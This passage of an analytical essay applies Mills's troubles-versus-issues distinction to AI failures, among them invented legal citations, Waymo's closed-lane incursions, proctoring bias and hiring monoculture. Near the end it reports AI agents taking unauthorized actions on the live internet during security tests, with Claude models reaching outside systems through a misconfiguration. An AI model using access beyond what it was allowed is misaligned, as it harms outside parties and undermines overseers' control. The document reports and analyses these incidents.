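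Courts have penalized lawyers for AI errors in their filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware ruling that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules with a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but spared the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations in three filings. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* covers a case with higher stakes, in which the invented material was police testimony.

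Suppose another lawyer had used the same model for the Massachusetts filings but had looked up each case. The model would have invented the same cases, and the lawyer would have deleted them. Failure to check therefore explains why this lawyer was in trouble and a colleague was not, but not why lawyers who don't check now file imaginary cases. Before chatbots, a careless lawyer might misquote a decision or cite one that a higher court had overturned, but would seldom have cited one that did not exist. All the lawyers who use these models are exposed to the tendency to fabricate, so comparing careful lawyers with careless ones will not reveal it, just as comparing people in Rose's country where everyone smokes would not reveal the effect of cigarettes.

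The next step is to substitute another model. Specialist legal research tools search a database of real decisions before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools. The tools have presumably improved since then, and lower rates would mean fewer bad filings for the same level of care. Still, the finding suggests that the cause is not limited to one company's chatbot.

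A user and a model can both contribute to a failure. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff. When he learned that his brief contained invented quotations from real cases, he only deleted the quotation marks, and the corrected version still misdescribed the decisions. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. A model may have invented the original quotations, but the lawyer was responsible for the correction, since by then he knew about the problem and only had to read the decisions.

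An institution could also intervene. The UNC article mentions a 2026 change to a state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, but this still depends on each lawyer. If a court ran every citation through a case database on the day of filing, it would also catch invented cases that careless lawyers missed, though not inaccurate descriptions of real cases.

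Fabricated citations only partly fit Mills's definition of a public issue. In his example of a slump, there aren't enough jobs for everyone, but any number of lawyers can check their citations. If they all did, the problem would disappear from the courts even if the models stayed the same. The cause is shared, but the remedy could in principle be personal. In practice, with enough filings, even a very small rate of carelessness produces cases every day.

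### A failure confined to one deployment

Sometimes changing the deployer is enough to prevent the failure. *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) mentions an error at the airline TUI that British air accident investigators reported in 2021. TUI's software for calculating the weight of passengers on each flight treated anyone registered as "Miss" as a child of about 77 pounds instead of an adult of about 152. Thirty women with that title would have made a plane about 2,250 pounds heavier than the airline thought.

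The software followed a fixed rule and was not a trained model, but the case is a useful contrast. No passenger caused the error, and a woman who registered as "Ms" would have avoided it only by luck. An airline that took passengers' ages from their dates of birth would not have had the problem. TUI's passengers shared the cause, but it did not extend beyond the airline, so TUI could remove it alone. It updated its software and said that it would use passengers' ages in future. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Johnson, 2023), a commentary on Ananny's essay, concludes that a private company or a single institution cannot solve such errors, which is wrong in this case.

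Responsibility for a system's settings can also be hard to assign to one organisation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system, which falsely matched 28 of them with arrest photographs. In Ananny's account, Amazon replied that the ACLU had misused the tool and had not followed the recommended thresholds for how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match. In principle, this reply is easy to test by running the same photographs at the recommended threshold. If the false matches disappear, the threshold explains them.

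But it also matters who chose the threshold. A police force that picks an unusually low one is responsible for it as deployer. If the force keeps the default, other forces probably will too, and the developer chose that default. Ananny similarly argues that blaming the customer leaves little room to ask which defaults are acceptable.

### One driving system in a whole fleet

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is both developer and deployer, and it owns all its cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describes how its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones once in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco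 Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the driving system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

Replacing the passengers would have changed nothing, since they were not driving, and replacing one car with another would probably not have helped, since seven did the same thing on the same day. That is only limited evidence of a fault in the driving system, because the seven also shared a road, and badly placed cones might have confused human drivers too. The Phoenix incidents strengthen the case because they happened in another state, at closures marked with ramp signs, and involved cars that used the same driving system as those in California. A better test would be to send human drivers and another company's robotaxis past the same cones.

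Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. The filing describes 13 incursions, so at most about a third of 1 per cent of the fleet was involved. Because the cars share one driving system, each incursion is evidence about every car, whereas 13 incursions by human drivers would be evidence about 13 people, whom the authorities might retrain or prosecute. The whole fleet can have the defect despite the low count, because most cars never met the conditions that trigger it.

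One change can also reach every car. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. But its cars still entered closed lanes after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles from two generations of the driving system, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of that month.

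The June update was a substitution at the model level, and the outcome did not change enough. The update may have reduced the rate of incursions, but nobody can judge that without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it. Still, when a fault continues after a fix, there is reason to examine how the developer finds and tests its fixes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which Waymo released an update in late 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations happened after that. By the summer, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman had already concluded that the problem lay in how Waymo finds and tests its fixes. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* described a widely shared video of a Waymo in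 a construction zone as the tip of an iceberg. Alternatively, closures and school buses may be separate hard problems that each need several attempts. Deciding between these explanations would require examining Waymo's testing records.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the ban became public six days later. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, quotes the department's phrase "imminent hazard". According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department saw "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed, while Waymo described "largely isolated incidents". Waymo claims that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That may be accurate, but it does not make the incursions isolated, because a shared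 driving system can make most journeys safer and still repeat one particular mistake.

Waymo's response also fits a shared cause better than isolated incidents. California's order applied only in that state, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Keeping cars off freeways is a deployer's remedy. It did not change how the driving system handled cones, and it took effect long before a better driving system could.

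### Exam proctoring and the choice of how far to look

When the pandemic moved exams online in 2020, many universities made students install software that watched them through their webcams and flagged movements that might indicate cheating. Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, served on a task force that examined his university's system, Respondus Monitor, and confirmed that it had a higher error rate for dark-skinned than light-skinned students. The vendor advised students of colour to light their faces from the front and be especially careful to keep their heads still.

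That advice treats the problem as one for each student to solve. It might have worked for someone with a good lamp, much as Mills's rich family escapes the city's problems by helicopter. But the error rate would have stayed the same for everyone without a good lamp, and students usually could not take the exam without the software.

Ananny locates the error in several places. The narrowest is the component that detected whether a face was present. The vendor promised an update to improve it but would not let the university have the improvement independently verified. Switching to a competitor might not have helped, because, as Ananny notes, proctoring companies often use the same off-the-shelf datasets and models. If so, part of the cause lay in the market, and one university could not fix it by changing suppliers.

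He also finds it was wrong to assume that students had a quiet room with nothing moving in the background. The university used to provide such rooms for exams on campus, but now students had to find their own. The task force suspected that this would be harder for poorer students, but had no data. The substitution here keeps the same student and software but moves the exam to a campus exam room.

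People at the university also contributed to the error. Nobody had asked about error rates before licensing the software, and the vendor had either not discovered or not disclosed that they were higher for some students. A flag led to an accusation only if a teacher believed it, so the outcome also depended on whether teachers knew about this difference. Ananny raises this concern and admits that the task force had no evidence about how well staff could be taught to recognise the pattern.

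Finally, he blames the economics of the university, which relied on large classes and on standardised exams that need little labour to supervise. A university with small classes, or with an honour code instead of supervision, could have avoided the flags however badly the software detected faces.

The remedy was much narrower than this list. The task force recommended dropping Respondus Monitor, mainly because it was unreliable, and the provost agreed. The university kept its large classes and the software that checks essays for plagiarism. Ananny points out that it could instead have abandoned all such surveillance, cut class sizes or adopted an honour code.

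His criticism is partly fair. If the university's only objection to the software is that it is unreliable, it could bring back a more accurate version without discussing whether it wants to watch students in their bedrooms. But the task force found no evidence that the system had harmed or discriminated against anyone there, and dropping it ended every student's exposure at once. Smaller classes would have cost far more, and the university would have needed an argument for them based on more than face detection.

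### What Ananny's essay shares with Mills

Ananny contrasts an "idiosyncratic quirk" that a company can fix privately with an error that has shared consequences and needs public regulation. His essay is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Mills's distinction to AI, but it does not cite Mills. It takes its idea of a public problem from other writers, including the philosopher John Dewey and the sociologists Joseph Gusfield and Noortje Marres. *Oops?* (Ananny and Hudson, 2025) also separates small errors that need one-off fixes from public problems that need auditing and governance, without mentioning Mills.

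Equating Ananny's quirks with personal troubles, and his public problems with public issues, therefore extends his argument, as does grouping the places where he finds the proctoring error by level and testing them by substitution. He offers no procedure for deciding between those places, and his theory gives him little reason to want one, because he holds that public problems are "always made, never found". Mills would accept part of this, since an issue in Mills's sense also needs a public that feels threatened. But the proctoring system was making more errors with dark-skinned students before the task force met. The task force found that difference, and the university then had to decide whose problem it was.

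## Job applicants rejected by shared screening software

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that an employer who picks staff by an arbitrary rule usually wrongs nobody. One of their examples is a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it serves the manager's own aims badly, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. An applicant has a real complaint if the manager discriminates by race or breaks a promise about the criteria, but then the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise rather than the arbitrariness.

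Creel and Hellman judge the case differently when many employers use the same rule. Someone rejected by one manager with odd standards can try another firm, but if most firms have bought the same software, they will face the same rule almost everywhere. Exclusion from most of a sector is a serious harm, and Creel and Hellman think it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. An accurate rule offers some justification because it helps employers, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough.

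A machine-learning system can learn an arbitrary rule by *overfitting*, which means treating accidents of its training data as general patterns. If the few graduates of Williams College in the data all happened to be terrible employees, the system may mark down every later applicant from Williams. Rival vendors that train on the same data may learn the same false pattern, so employers that buy from different vendors may still reject the same applicants.

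In Mills's terms, a rejected applicant has a personal trouble while applying elsewhere can still work, and something closer to a public issue once it can't. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. *Systemic rejection* occurs when a person is rejected from every position they applied for. Creel and Hellman explain why systemic rejection would matter, but it takes data to show whether monoculture causes much of it.

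### One vendor's records

The best data so far come from pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to large employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed its records from December 2018 to December 2022 in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). In that time, 3,372,132 people made 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could make the researchers remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

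An applicant to one of these employers plays 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already do the job from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications do not get a recommendation.

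Bommasani and colleagues count "not recommended" as a rejection. This is a reasonable assumption, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications and few employers would read them all, but the researchers did not see what employers did with the recommendations. Some clients also preferred to receive the scores in more than two bands.

### The independence baseline

Some applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if employers had nothing in common. To find out whether shared software increases the number of such applicants, the researchers needed a *null model*, an assumption about how often outcomes would coincide without the suspected shared cause. They used the simplest one, the *independence baseline*, which is the rate at which outcomes would coincide if each decision were independent of the others.

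Suppose, as a simplification, that every position turns down 41.8 per cent of its applicants, independently of the others. Someone who applies to four positions would then have a chance of 0.418⁴, or about 3 per cent, of being turned down for all of them. In fact, 10 per cent of the people who applied to four positions were turned down for all four. For ten positions, the same calculation gives about 0.016 per cent, or one person in 6,000, but the actual figure was 4 per cent.

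The simplification matters because positions differ in how many people they turn down, and someone who applies to one selective position may well apply to others. The paper's own baseline therefore uses the actual positions. If an applicant applied to *k* positions, and position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants, the baseline chance that all of them turn the applicant down is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

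Averaging this over everyone who made *k* applications gives the baseline rate of systemic rejection, which is the rate that would result if each of the *k* applications had come from a different person. The observed rate was above this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain (χ² = 18,481, p < 0.001).

The simplified version is still useful for seeing which of the two headline figures is the sturdier.

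| Rejection rate at every position | Expected to fail at all four | Expected to fail at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 3.1% | 0.016% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Observed | 10% | 4% |

The excess among people who made four applications would disappear if they had mostly chosen positions that reject 60 per cent of applicants. No plausible rejection rate explains the excess among people who made ten, because independent decisions would lead to 4 per cent being rejected all ten times only if each position rejected 72 per cent. However, only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. About 84 per cent of the 3.37 million applicants applied only once through pymetrics, so its models could not have rejected them repeatedly.

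### Shared software or persistent differences between applicants

The independence baseline treats one person's applications as if they came from several strangers, so it removes everything that stays the same from one application to the next. That includes how the shared software rates the applicant, but also the applicant's abilities, and an unqualified candidate would be rejected by ten unconnected human recruiters too.

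This effect can be larger than it seems. Suppose no employers share software, and half of all applicants have a 20 per cent chance of rejection at each position while the other half have a 63.6 per cent chance. The average is still 41.8 per cent, but about 8 per cent of applicants would be rejected for all four positions, compared with 3 per cent if everyone had the average chance. People who find work also stop applying, so those who make ten applications probably include an unusually large share whom employers keep rejecting.

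Bommasani and colleagues try to support their baseline by comparing pymetrics with ordinary hiring. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented applicants to 108 large American companies and recorded which led to a callback. Some of these companies may have used screening algorithms, but probably not all from one vendor. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 per cent got no callback, against a baseline of 33.3 per cent. Across all numbers of applications, the results fitted well with companies deciding independently (p = 0.69).

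So systemic rejection exceeded the baseline where one vendor did all the screening, but not where many employers screened in their own ways. This contrast is not strong evidence against pymetrics, because the two groups of applicants were different. Kline and his co-authors invented applicants whose résumés were about equally appealing to each employer, apart from the traits being studied, such as race and age. Real applicants differ much more. The invented applicants had few lasting differences in quality that could have led to repeated rejections, so their results would probably look independent even if real applicants' results at the same companies did not. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection.

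A more specific reason to suspect the software is that applicants could take pymetrics' game-based tests only once every 330 days, and the company used the stored results for any further applications in that time. Someone who played badly, perhaps because of a headache or a slow computer, would have that result used in applications to other employers for almost a year. A candidate who has a bad interview can start afresh at the next one. If models for different jobs give similar weight to the same features of how people play, they will turn down the same people.

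The models were mostly different. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one employer and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people applied to both employers in such a pair using the same model. On the earlier table of levels, the suspected cause is therefore less one model's parameters than the developer's choices to use the same games for everyone, keep the results and train every model in much the same way. Letting rejected applicants replay the games straight away would be a fairly direct test. If many then passed, their abilities could not be the whole explanation for the rejections.

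### What happens if people apply more widely

Because the models always give the same output for the same gameplay, the researchers could ask what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which an economist studying human recruiters cannot do. When pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on 495 models, 939 applicants had usable results. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11 per cent.

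This is the two-way substitution test on a large scale, with the person kept the same and the position changed. It rules out the worst fear about monoculture, that one vendor could blacklist someone from all work. It also means that nobody in the sample had results so poor that every model rejected them.

Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also tested a more realistic case. They linked each person to the models that had scored other people who applied to the same places, assuming that such people have similar preferences and constraints. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, whereas 10 would have been enough if rejections were independent.

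Fifteen extra applications are a burden, but most people could manage them. Applicants can respond individually by applying to more jobs, though the shared screening process may have increased the number of applications they need. Success in the simulation means getting one recommendation, which only puts an applicant in front of a human recruiter. Getting an interview would take more applications, and getting a job would take even more.

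### Racial disparities that disappear in the total

The same records show a problem that can affect people who apply only once. American regulators look for *adverse impact*, which exists when a hiring process selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was nine-tenths of the rate for White applicants, above the four-fifths threshold.

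Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each position separately rather than this total, because the American rules are about particular jobs. If a vendor's software recommended only men for work as doctors and only women for work as nurses, its totals could still look fair. When they tested each position, 10.6 per cent of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 per cent had it against Asian applicants. The first group of positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black people, and the second received about 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models for these positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have succeeded.

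The figures cover only positions where at least 30 applicants gave their race, and about 60 per cent of applicants have no race on record. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may have a legitimate need for the test. Still, this pattern is hard to attribute to the individual applicants. The games contain no overt information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so a rejected applicant could not have noticed the disparity. Anyone who checked only the vendor's totals would also have missed it.

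The data do not show whether the client or pymetrics caused the adverse impact. The client chose the employees on whom pymetrics trained its model, and pymetrics chose the games and the method. If adverse impact clusters at a few clients, their choice of employees is the more likely cause, but if it appears for the same kinds of job at many clients, the games are more likely to be the cause.

### With fixed jobs, somebody always misses out

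In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan argue that critics have misunderstood how monoculture affects employment. They point out that firms generally want to fill a certain number of jobs. If a shared algorithm ranks you second, the first firm hires the person above you and the next firm hires you. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because higher-ranked candidates drop out as they find work.

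Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C is jobless in the two that put C last. If all six rankings are equally likely, C's chance of being jobless is 2/6.

In a *polyculture*, each firm has its own algorithm. Each firm has six possible rankings, so there are 36 pairs. C is jobless if Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its rankings), which gives six pairs. C is also jobless if Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which gives another six. The total is 12 out of 36, the same one-third.

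Two jobs among three people always leave one person without a job. Polyculture, in which firms use separate algorithms, is not necessarily safer for a candidate, who can miss out without being ranked last by every algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan show that with 90 firms and 100 candidates, someone whom every algorithm ranks second can end up jobless if each algorithm has a different favourite.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that passing the first screening is worth much in itself. In an unpublished paper, Creel holds that only people whose applications reach a human have had a chance at the job. They compare this with saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or encouragement, but think it does little good if no job follows. If they are right, we can learn little about harm from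 the rate of systemic rejection by screening software until we know who got the jobs.

Their argument works well against the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work. A fixed number of jobs limits how many people can be hired, just as the curve in Mary's class limited the number of A's to one. But Creel and Hellman mainly objected to every employer rejecting the same particular people for the same bad reason, and it matters to those people who misses out and for how long.

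Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the case where jobs last one year and the shared algorithm never changes its ranking, so the same person is jobless every year. They reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that polyculture can be just as rigid. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. The next year both firms reverse their rankings and hire A and C again, leaving B jobless twice.

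The example proves that this can happen but gives no reason to think it happens often. How long a shared algorithm's judgement of someone lasts is an empirical question; pymetrics kept its results for 330 days. Hedden and Raghavan describe their models as idealised, and note that real firms don't all hire at once and real candidates don't apply everywhere. In the model, eight months out of work while employers work down their lists may be only a delay, but the applicant still has to pay rent during that time.

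### Which structure explains which fact

The dispute becomes easier to follow if each explanation goes with its own question, as in Garfinkel's example of the exam.

| Question | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Why did this model turn down this applicant and not another? | How the applicant played, compared with the employees on whom pymetrics trained the model |
| Why do the same people fail repeatedly, more often than under independence? | Stored results and similar models, or lasting differences between applicants, in unknown proportions |
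| Why do some positions select Black applicants at a much lower rate? | The client's choice of employees, the vendor's games, or both |
| Why is a given number of people out of work? | Mainly the number of jobs |

Only the last row resembles Mills's slump. In that case, neither breaking up the vendor nor advising applicants to play the games better would help. If the software makes employers worse at finding suitable staff, it could eventually eliminate some jobs, but neither Bommasani and colleagues nor Hedden and Raghavan measured that.

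The second row most needs further evidence, because the cause of persistent rejection affects what anyone should do. The vendor can fix the problem cheaply if it comes from stored results, but changing vendors will mostly not help if it comes from differences in skill. A researcher could help identify the cause by checking whether the same applicants are also rejected by employers that do not use pymetrics.

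### When the screeners are language models

Employers are increasingly using large language models to read résumés, and these models may agree with one another even when different companies make them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those résumés may have been a bad fit for the job.

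Kim and colleagues also simulated a market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, and the results support Hedden and Raghavan. When all firms used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favourites had several offers and could choose. Monoculture also made applying more widely less useful. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When the firms shared a model, that person was only about twice as likely. This is bad for applicants who respond to rejection by trying harder, but good for those who have no time to fill in 30 forms, because there are only 30 jobs, and each one won through extra applications is lost to someone else.

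How often models agree may depend on whether employers let them decline to choose between candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models' errors coincided less often than expected by chance when the models could decline. When they had to choose, the errors of three strong models coincided more than 75 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 50 per cent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the null model used for comparison.

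Language models may share biases as well as errors. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten openly available language models from ten organisations. They compared each *base* model, which has learned only to predict text, with its *post-trained* version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each test presented a vacancy in one of 76 occupations and two invented candidates, and asked the model which to call back. The researchers then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and kept the rest of the profile the same. They ran 121,600 trials on each model.

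A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6 per cent with the base models to 17.3 per cent with the post-trained ones. If each model were equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the rate would be about 1 per cent.

Most of the rise probably has an innocent explanation, because one candidate in every pair has to lose and good judges should often agree on which. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well candidates' skills, degrees and past job titles matched the vacancy, and their agreement on matters other than demographic traits rose much more than their agreement in bias. An exclusion rate of 17.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence of unfairness by itself.

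The differences between groups are more worrying, because the profiles were otherwise the same. With post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups, and the split was mainly by age. Candidates whose graduation dates made them over 45 had an average exclusion rate of 20.1 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for those under 35. The excess share is (20.1 − 14.5) / 20.1, so about 28 per cent of the exclusions among older candidates were beyond what the younger candidates' rate would have produced. This comparison is unusually clean because the researchers set the ages themselves. In eight of the ten models, post-training made callbacks less favourable to older candidates.

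An older applicant who hears nothing from ten employers cannot see this pattern, and might reasonably conclude that her skills are out of date. *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over screening software, also includes a claim of age discrimination. Bone and colleagues used short, invented profiles and models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and did not study any employer's system. Their results are a reason to audit the models that employers use, but they cannot show how many older applicants those models reject.

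### Randomising or diversifying the screening

Creel and Hellman want to keep the same people from being rejected repeatedly, rather than find each arbitrary rule. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still make mistakes about different people. For example, ten models might each wrongly reject a different one of ten well-qualified applicants. If every employer uses the same model, the same applicant is rejected everywhere. If the software instead picks one of the ten models at random for each decision, employers lose no accuracy, and every applicant has a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken rejection each time and a one-in-10,000 chance of four in a row.

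Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds. They argue that such lotteries will tend to reduce systemic exclusion if it is already common enough or there are enough decision-makers. The benefit depends on how correlated employers' decisions already are, how many people each employer selects and how widely applicants' claims differ.

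Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving every applicant some chance. Equal chances seem fair when people have equal claims, but some candidates are better qualified than others. Even if fairness did require this, a lottery could do worse than a fixed choice. If two people should ideally have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against crude lotteries, but a much weaker one against choosing at random between equally accurate models, which mainly affects the people those models rate differently.

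Buying from more vendors is the more obvious remedy, and Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a whole sector of hiring. But the 20 per cent of applicants who got no interviews in Kim and colleagues' simulation were applying to firms that used a mixture of models. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) reasonably argue that variety among vendors, models or criteria is valuable only if it gives different people opportunities. A regulator who wants variety would therefore have to compare the same applicants' outcomes across employers, which separate audits of each employer cannot do. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could also develop their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections.

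Employers may themselves benefit from using different screening algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can together find better candidates than one algorithm of similar quality, because each adds some independent information. Separate algorithms are also more likely to give an unproven candidate a chance. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates chose slightly better candidates than the separate algorithms did. But they concede that building such an algorithm might require asking every hiring manager to assess every candidate, which is the work that employers bought the software to avoid.

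## Detecting a shared cause: counting incidents and rerunning them

The pymetrics study could count repeated rejections because the company had kept a record of every applicant, including the ones its models recommended. Most AI harms leave no such complete record. An investigator usually has only reports from people who noticed that something went wrong, and must decide whether the problems have one cause or many unrelated ones. The investigator can check whether there are more reports than usual and, unlike with an economic slump, can also rerun the task that the AI system failed.

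### Reports without a denominator

The AI Incident Database is a public archive where editors file press stories and other reports of AI incidents. Its *Incident 1633* covers a July 2026 security test in which AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by automatically scanning news stories.

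Like the database of invented legal citations, both collections supply only numerators. Neither has the denominator that a failure rate needs, the number of times people used the system. Roughly,

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that somebody reports.

If use grows by half in a year and the share of incidents that people report grows by 40 per cent, the number of reports more than doubles (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1), even though the system is as reliable as before.

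The reported share is the hardest term to estimate. Opposing lawyers tend to discover invented court cases because they look them up, while someone who gets wrong advice about a tax form may never find out. Journalists also cover some failures more than others, so the number of reports about an incident is a better measure of press interest than of harm. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about a search engine's defamatory autocomplete suggestions in 2011 and 27 about a robot that killed a worker at a German Volkswagen plant, but only four about the 2026 security test.

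The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. The 19 actions in the security test count as one. The archive also groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first case, as "variants". This keeps the archive tidy but makes it a poor source of statistics on shared causes. If one fault in one model harms a thousand people, the archive may record them all in a single entry, though it would list a thousand unrelated failures separately.

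A developer with complete records still has to decide where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and disclosed them in July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

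Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the failure rate of a Claude model, because a useful rate counts only the runs in which the failure was possible, and in most of the 481 million runs the model probably had no way to reach an outside system.

The cases are more informative than the rates. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it anyway. The shared cause was in the deployer's settings, and Anthropic found it by reading the transcripts, without statistics.

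### What a control chart can detect

When reports arrive regularly, an investigator can at least check whether this week's number is unusual. Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell telephone system, invented the *control chart* in the 1920s to make the same check in factories. The chart plots defects over time, with limits that a steady process will seldom cross.

Suppose a company gets 20 incident reports in a usual week. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, and √20 is about 4.5. Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations from the mean:

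20 ± 3 × √20, or about 7 and 33.

A week with 28 reports therefore needs no special explanation, while a week with 41 suggests that something changed. A steady process would produce 34 or more reports in about one week in 370, and 41 or more in about one week in 40,000.

The change could be in the model, the number of users or the amount of publicity. If use had doubled, the expected count would be 40, and 41 would be an ordinary week. When usage is known, plotting incidents per thousand uses corrects for changes in it. The square-root rule also fails when reports come in batches. One faulty update that makes 15 people complain on the same afternoon is a single event, and counting it as 15 will raise too many alarms.

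Modest changes take a long time to detect. If the true rate rose from 20 a week to 25, only about one week in 20 would cross the upper limit, so on average the company would wait nearly five months for the first alarm.

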